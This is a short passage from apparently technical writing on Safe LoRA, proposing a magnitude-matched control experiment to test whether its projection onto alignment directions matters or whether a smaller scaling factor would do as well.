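For Safe LoRA, the same test would need another control, because C shrinks an update as well as changing its direction. An experimenter could multiply the original update by a single number to match the size of the repaired one, then compare the two models. If the shrunken update were just as safe and useful, the alignment directions in V wouldn't matter, and the user could get the same result by lowering the scaling factor α.
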